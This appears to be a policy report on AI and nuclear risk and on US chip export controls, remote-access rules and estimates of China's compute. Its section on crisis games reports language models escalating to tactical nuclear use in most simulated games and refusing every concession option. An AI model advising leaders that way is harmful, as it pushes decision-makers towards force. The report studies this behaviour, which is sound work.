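AI would matter more if it helped someone get fissile material, for example by helping engineers with an enrichment plant or helping buyers disguise their orders. It would also matter more to a state that already has most of what it needs, because weapon design and engineering make up much more of the remaining work. Iran, for example, had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade, before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. But such a state also has its own scientists and can run open-weight models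 that no company monitors, so company safeguards are weakest against the users who could gain the most.

Public evidence on nuclear uplift is thin, largely because of secrecy. American law treats much weapon design information as classified even when a private person works it out independently, so a company cannot easily write its own test questions or grade the answers. Anthropic leaves this testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, and does not publish the results. In 2025 the two announced a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear questions from those of students and engineers, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 listed nuclear and radiological risk as a subject for further research and set no formal capability threshold for it. Nobody has published a nuclear counterpart to Hong's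 laboratory trial in biology, and such a study is unlikely to appear.

The nuclear powers could agree to test their own companies' models and share their conclusions without revealing the test questions. But guarding fissile material stops bomb-makers whether or not they use AI, and states already have an agency and a treaty for that. So an agreement on AI would probably remove only a small share of this risk.

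### Where AI could enter the chain of command

Before someone with the authority to launch nuclear weapons decides whether to use them, sensors warn of an attack, analysts work out what the warning means, and advisers set out options. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. A leader who wants to launch before the missiles land may have only minutes to decide.

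Warning systems have to detect an event that almost never happens. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and that the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. An alarm then has about a 9% chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to 50%. Officers would be right to trust the better system more, but half its alarms would still be false, and officers would have had less practice at questioning them.

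A second sensor makes confirmed false alarms much rarer if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such sensors, each with one false alarm in 100,000 days, would both give a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days. But if a single AI program merges the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, one flaw in the program can make both sources appear to agree.

Analysts also try to judge whether a rival is preparing to attack. In the early 1980s the KGB fed tens of thousands of weighted factors into a computer model of the balance between the superpowers. Its officers abroad had orders to look for signs of an American first strike, and some sent home alarming reports that they did not believe. An AI system that summarised such reports could make them sound more certain than the officers who wrote them were.

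At the advice stage, a program might rank a leader's options or draft a recommendation. The leader would still decide, but under time pressure might do little more than approve the first option on the list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects this problem if governments do not define which decisions humans must make. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he told Voice of America that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime. He added that China's military wants AI partly to act faster than its adversaries.

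No government has openly proposed giving AI the authority to launch. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that would have let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the crew had lost contact with the leadership. Going further is strategically tempting. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less power to call it off. Such automation would also leave nobody to catch a mistake.

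AI could also make command systems safer. Better software might reject false alarms or process data quickly enough to give a leader five more minutes to think. The benefit depends largely on whether governments use the extra time to deliberate or to strike sooner.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, though he later admitted he had not been sure. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

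Petrov doubted the warning for several reasons. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, which the satellite system did not take into account. He also knew that the system was new and had weaknesses, so he did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked on a different principle and whose errors were independent of the satellite system's, showed nothing.

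Today's systems could deprive an officer in his position of all three. A program that had already combined the satellite and radar data might give him a single assessment, and he might accept it because the program had been accurate for years. A rule requiring human involvement would not fix this, because an officer who trusts the screen and passes the alarm on would satisfy it.

Petrov's sound judgement does not prove that people are reliable. Earlier that month, Soviet commanders had mistaken a Korean airliner for a spy plane, and a Soviet pilot shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Historians also disagree about how close the world came to war in Petrov's case, because he could not launch anything and other officers stood between him and the Soviet leadership.

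### Crisis games played by language models

Researchers cannot observe nuclear crises in which AI advises the leaders, so they simulate them. In an early and much-cited 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five language models that are now mainly of historical interest, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran invented countries. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated to a statistically significant degree, some of them suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases.

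The study by Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and a much richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that made the move learned of the change.

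At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76%. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Time pressure seemed to make nuclear escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. When it played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

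Full nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step (in one case, a campaign of nuclear strikes), and the accident feature escalated it to all-out war. A LessWrong critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's chart of model behaviour counts such accidents together with deliberate choices. Payne explains the two cases in his text, but accidents happened in 86% of the games, so some of the tactical strikes behind the 95% figure may also have been accidental.

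The closest thing to a later check uses a different design, so it is not a replication. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tests eight American and Chinese models with standalone multiple-choice questions. Its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises, put different real countries in the deciding role. The researchers asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

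In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats appeared in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

These results look far milder than Payne's, but part of the gap comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne's figure is per game, and an average game had about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest could come from the pressure that builds up during a game, the accidents or the scenarios.

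The benchmark's more useful finding may be that the models' answers were unstable. Asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect real doctrine. Sentences that raised the stakes and mentioned a nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices by up to eight percentage points, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

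A model's answers in a crisis did not reliably predict its answers to other nuclear questions. Gemini was the model most likely to choose no escalation in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate in 69% of its answers about arms control. Every model answered no at least 99% of the time when asked whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. Those answers don't show how much technical help a model would give someone building a bomb.

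### What the games can and cannot show

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games in which language models play each other provide data about the models and very little about people. Both researchers work on war games, which they value as a way to study how humans judge under pressure. The escalation does not surprise them. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and resolve and has much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and models have no access to the doubts that officials express in private.

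If this explanation is right, a model used as an adviser would be biased towards force, and its users might not notice. The instructions in Payne's game also encouraged force. One scenario included a line telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this line when it justified a strategic nuclear threat.

Neither Payne nor Jensen's team compared models with human players. Lamparth and colleagues did so in an earlier game about a US-China crisis and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game offered no nuclear options.

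These studies cannot show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Nobody outside a few governments knows what software their command systems contain, and the programs that process radar data may have little in common with a chatbot. A model in a real headquarters would have different instructions and secret data, and several officers would read its output before a leader did. Jensen and colleagues leave the crucial experiment, which would test whether experienced officers make different decisions when they have a model's advice, to future research.

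The results are more useful to defence ministries deciding what to buy. A ministry has good reason to reject an AI adviser that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next. It should also test any model under deadlines, because a model that seems cautious without them may behave quite differently when time is short.

### The pledges on human control

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's official summary included the same point. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, says years of such talks made the agreement possible (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*).

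The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could misread radar data, overstate the threat and recommend a strike, and the pledge would still hold as long as a person gave the order.

The UN General Assembly went further in its first resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the operative text. That text demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI, so it covers much more than the final order.

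No nuclear weapons state voted for the UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against it. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the 118 states in favour could not impose the demand on the states that have the weapons. RSIS nevertheless sees the resolution as a platform for continued talks. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more cautious, and argues that rivalry and uneven commitments limit the resolution.

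Despite the vote, seven of the nine nuclear powers have promised human control in some form, all except Israel and North Korea, according to Jensen and colleagues. They seem willing to make the promise but unwilling to let the Assembly demand it of them. The American delegation objected more broadly to a separate resolution on military AI, saying it risked leading to a "global governance regime". That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States among the five, according to the United Nations.

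The latest commitment is the least clear. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what they had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". In the same interview, he gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

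China's account is different. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military or nuclear decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's own view rather than an agreement between the two men. Xi had already used the phrase with Trump in September, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

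No joint text appears to exist, and VOA reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. The two accounts do not contradict each other, and leaders sometimes agree on things their press offices leave out. But the only public evidence for a military commitment is the US Treasury secretary's description of a private conversation.

On Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding covers military decisions in general, whereas the Lima statement covered only nuclear use. But even on that account it is weaker than Lima, because it requires that humans be involved, not that they keep control. A person who has ten seconds to approve a machine's plan is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep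 humans in charge of military AI*. They would first have to settle what counts as a major operation and how much human participation is enough.

### Whether an easy agreement should lead

One reasonable argument for putting human control of nuclear weapons first is that rivals can agree on it. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle in 2024 even though their governments were quarrelling over chips, Taiwan and trade.

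But if no leader planned to give AI the authority to launch, a promise not to do so is easy to make and removes little risk. Leaders are more tempted to use AI in earlier steps, where faster warning and analysis might bring a military advantage, and the Lima pledge doesn't cover those uses.

No one can check the promise, either. Satellite images cannot show whether a command post's software only displays data or also recommends a strike. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret computer systems in the world, and engineers could change the code after the inspector left. Governments probably keep the promise on launch authority anyway, because it suits them. Rules on using AI for warning or advice would be harder to trust, since each side might fear that the other was cheating to gain speed.

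Defenders say the pledges establish a norm. An officer or official who opposes an automated system can point to a president's public promise, and a later government that wants to break it has to explain why. This could matter most in a country where the military is pressing for speed and political leaders are unsure. The effect is plausible but hard to measure.

They also argue that a shared principle opens channels between militaries. So far, talks seem to have led to the principle more than the reverse, since Shanahan credits unofficial talks with producing the Lima statement. Sarah Beran, a former White House official, recalls in the same KPBS report that unofficial meetings also helped to restore military contacts after China cut them off in 2022. American officials used those meetings to float ideas about the level and subjects of the military talks, then negotiated the details formally.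 A pledge could still give such meetings an approved subject, which is useful when talks on other nuclear issues are stalled. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. China has less reason to accept limits because it has over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

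The formula V = H × r × a × c helps compare a bare pledge with detailed rules on warning and advice. Suppose the harm is 100 units (these figures are again invented). A pledge that removes 1% of the harm, with a 95% chance of agreement and a 95% chance of compliance, scores 0.9. Detailed rules that remove 10%, with a 30% chance of agreement and a 50% chance of compliance, score 1.5. But a pledge that removed 2% would score 1.8, so the ranking depends on how much harm a pledge would prevent, which nobody knows.

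Washington and Beijing endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024, so the high chance of agreement is a weaker argument for putting the issue first. Repeating the commitment at the top of a new agenda would gain little. The open questions are about scope. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war or make one worse, and he wants governments to work them out before they pay "a terrible price".

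Two militaries could do that without showing each other any code. They could work through an invented false alarm together and discuss at what points a person should have stopped it. Each could then declare rules, for example that no alert will rest on a single sensor or program, that officers will see the raw warnings as well as the software's verdict, and that an adviser model must give stable answers before any command post uses it. Neither side could verify the other's declaration, but each would have reason to follow such rules whatever the other did, because a false alarm in its own system could start a war that destroyed it.

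## How the controls on AI chips work

Governments can count AI chips for much the same reasons that inspectors can weigh uranium. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to ship, install and supply with power. Moving a thousand servers across a border takes far longer than sending a trained model, which is a file that can cross in seconds. Training the largest models also takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and a building that holds that many is hard to hide.

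Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips but has no factories for making them. Foundries are factories that make chips other companies design, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Foundries buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging companies join the processor and memory, and server makers build the packaged chips into racks.

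Much of this chain lies outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends American licence requirements to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, even if it never enters the United States.

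### From the first rule to the H200 licences

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China with the same computing speed but slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and instead limited total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed, and TPP relative to chip size. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS justified the changes as a way to stop China from modernising its military with critical American technologies.

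Later rules applied further up the supply chain. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment. The following month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries and packaging companies should make on the companies whose chips they produce.

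The Biden administration's last major rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader. Known as the diffusion rule, it covered chip exports worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and added a control on the weights (trained parameters) of the most capable closed models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half.

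Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. That month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the control by replacing this presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The seller must show that the sales will not cause a shortage for American buyers, check its customer and have the chips tested before shipment. Sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences.

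### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still use them through remote access, which means renting the computing power of chips in another country's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers (National Law Review, 2026).

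BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes their role as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue it.

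A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, so it includes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries under such embargoes, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

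BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. Suppose an operator rents 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips in Spain and 300 in Portugal to a Chinese company. The 800 chips together exceed the threshold, but neither group does alone, so the operator needs a licence only if the two sites are linked.

A chip seller has to find out which companies its data-centre customer serves and who owns those companies. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller also has to detect intermediaries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covers renting to a company outside the listed countries if that company trains or supplies models for a user inside them.

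The requirement also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company years later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator must get a licence for it. Data centres that provided such access before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption against direct sales of most advanced chips to Chinese companies.

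BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products for shoppers or posts for social media users, unless they generate text, images or other new content. Katten's lawyers point out a contradiction in the rule. Its operative text exempts recommender systems, but its introduction allows data centres serving them to continue for only 90 days before they need a licence.

BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on illegally. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions. Shortly before the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would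 have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign foundries make chips they design themselves. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this when the designer is from China or certain other countries. This also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers cannot get "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

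The rule leaves open two routes to American technology. It does not cover chips installed in data centres inside the United States, because they have never been exported. It also formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

### What 12 million TPP can do

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number it handles. An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, so the score is the same. A data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, because one more would take the total past 12,000,000. For Nvidia's newer B200, which scores 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

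The time a training run needs follows from the number of chips:

time = operations in the run ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. With 758 H100s, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the denominator is 758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

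| Training run | Time on 758 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 4 months | 970 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 2 years | 5,800 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 53 years | 146,000 |

The smallest run in the table matches DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, based on its published size and training data. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, near the middle figure and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, near the largest. Eight-bit arithmetic, which some developers now use for part of their training, would roughly halve the times, to about 2 months, 1 year and 26 years. The table also assumes that the chips work only on the training run and never break down.

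Training times of 53 and 26 years are clearly prohibitive. Even two years is long in this industry, because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. But a company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 without anyone needing a licence, and could adapt an existing open-weight model in days.

Everyday use needs much less computing power. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, and V3 uses 37 billion at a time. Generating text involves a lot of waiting for memory, so chips run well below their top speed. Even at 10% of that speed, the 758 chips would produce about a million tokens a second, enough for more than four million people to use 20,000 tokens each a day. AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so the chips could serve far fewer people running agents.

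A company that needs more capacity to run models for customers can spread the work over several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each, because one user's conversation doesn't depend on another's. Training is much harder to split up because the chips have to combine their results every few seconds, and a network built for that would probably make the sites count as linked. The threshold therefore mainly limits large training runs, although BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models.

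TPP is an incomplete measure because it doesn't include memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory, so it runs large models better.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology. A company renting computing power over the internet receives none of these. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power to regulate such rentals. Congress did not pass the bill, and BIS issued its rule anyway.

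BIS responds that it regulates the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to ship a chip, and a data centre that later changes the chip's use needs one for what BIS calls a transfer within the country. This argument is strongest for new shipments, since export rules have long considered how a buyer plans to use a product. It is weaker for a chip that has been installed in the same data centre for three years, because the chip doesn't move when a Chinese customer logs in.

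BIS's claims about what its earlier rule covered are more contentious. The 2023 rule restricted chips sent abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this phrase always covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it encourages companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. The National Law Review analysis ridicules the idea of a ban that nobody had noticed, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable".

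BIS issued the rule without first seeking public comment and is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A court could eventually decide whether the agency exceeded its powers. Congress could make much of the dispute irrelevant by writing limits on remote access into law, as one pending bill would do.

### Enforcement and the bills in Congress

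Licences leave most of the enforcement to sellers, who have to know their customers. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American suppliers may not sell controlled goods without a licence. A listed company can get around the restriction by buying through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended this extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

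Neither tool lets BIS locate a chip after delivery. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether anyone has diverted exported AI chips. Inspections, company statements and location signals could all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, needs at least 26 milliseconds to go there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The main weakness is that a smuggler who extracts the chip's secret key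 could have another device answer in its place.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, told Congress in March 2026 that chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track chips, though they never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track where chips are for US government audits. That makes the association's objection hard to defend, at least for tracking by software.

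Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March provides only for "periodic" inspections and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about inspections is sound, because an owner who knows when inspectors will come can borrow chips for the day to replace missing ones.

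Location checks can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but they don't stop a company in Beijing from renting it remotely. Customer checks address that separate problem.

Two other bills are moving through Congress with the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act aims to make allied countries stop selling certain chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put all three bills into the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

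### Allied controls and China's reply

Chip controls work less well if China can buy the machines to make its own chips, and several of the most important machines are Dutch or Japanese. The Netherlands has never licensed the sale of ASML's most advanced lithography machines to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan began requiring export licences for some less advanced equipment. Much trade remains legal, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

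Under the Match Act, American officials would negotiate with allies for a period and then directly impose controls on foreign companies' sales. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has given technical advice on the bill without endorsing it. An early version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current text would allow it with American permission. The Dutch and Japanese governments would still be negotiating under a threat, which could make them less willing to share information on smuggling or join other American initiatives.

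China's leverage comes from minerals. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) in the newsletter Global Rift. Manufacturers need some of these metals for the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

China has used this leverage in stages. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and defence systems. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that many observers saw this as retaliation for new American chip restrictions. In April 2025, during the dispute over Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths. That October it added five more and claimed authority over some foreign-made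 products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made using American technology.

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October 2025, China paused the October rules and the minerals ban for a year. It has since extended both pauses by two months. The pause on the October rules now ends on 10 January 2027, when the two countries' trade truce also expires, and the pause on the minerals ban ends on 27 January. The April 2025 licences and a ban on sales to the American military remain in force. Because the extensions are short, American manufacturers know that Beijing can restore the paused controls within weeks.

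The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries as part of the same truce as China's first pause, and both took effect in the same month. American officials keep chip controls out of talks on AI, but they have already bargained with at least one export control in trade talks.

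## What the chip controls have achieved and what they cost

The case for the chip controls depends on three claims: the controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, the shortage delays their AI models, and the delay makes the United States and its allies safer. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third, even though the third is the reason for the policy.

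### How much compute China has

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the shares at 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so they describe the first half of 2025. They cover only known clusters, and a company running smuggled chips has good reason not to disclose its cluster. They also count clusters by location, so a data centre in Malaysia that works entirely for a Chinese company counts towards the rest of the world.

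Other ways of counting put China's share of AI computing power between 5% and 14%. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share has been falling, and it excludes smuggled chips.

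The most useful figure for judging the controls is how much computing power Chinese companies can use, regardless of who owns the chips or where they are. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the top 8-bit speed of a single Nvidia H100.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
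| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented chips outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. A second analyst, who had not seen this figure, worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He admits in ChinaTalk that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

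### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total through 2025 higher, at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI blended two estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to allegations in indictments and press investigations, left legitimate supply chains or went missing. Epoch AI lowered that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles.

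Two cases account for most of the documented chips. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case has led to a conviction that establishes how many chips reached China.

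The range is wide mainly because Epoch AI puts the detection rate between 10% and 80%. For the same documented cases, the lower rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the higher one. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud for its median guess of 25%.

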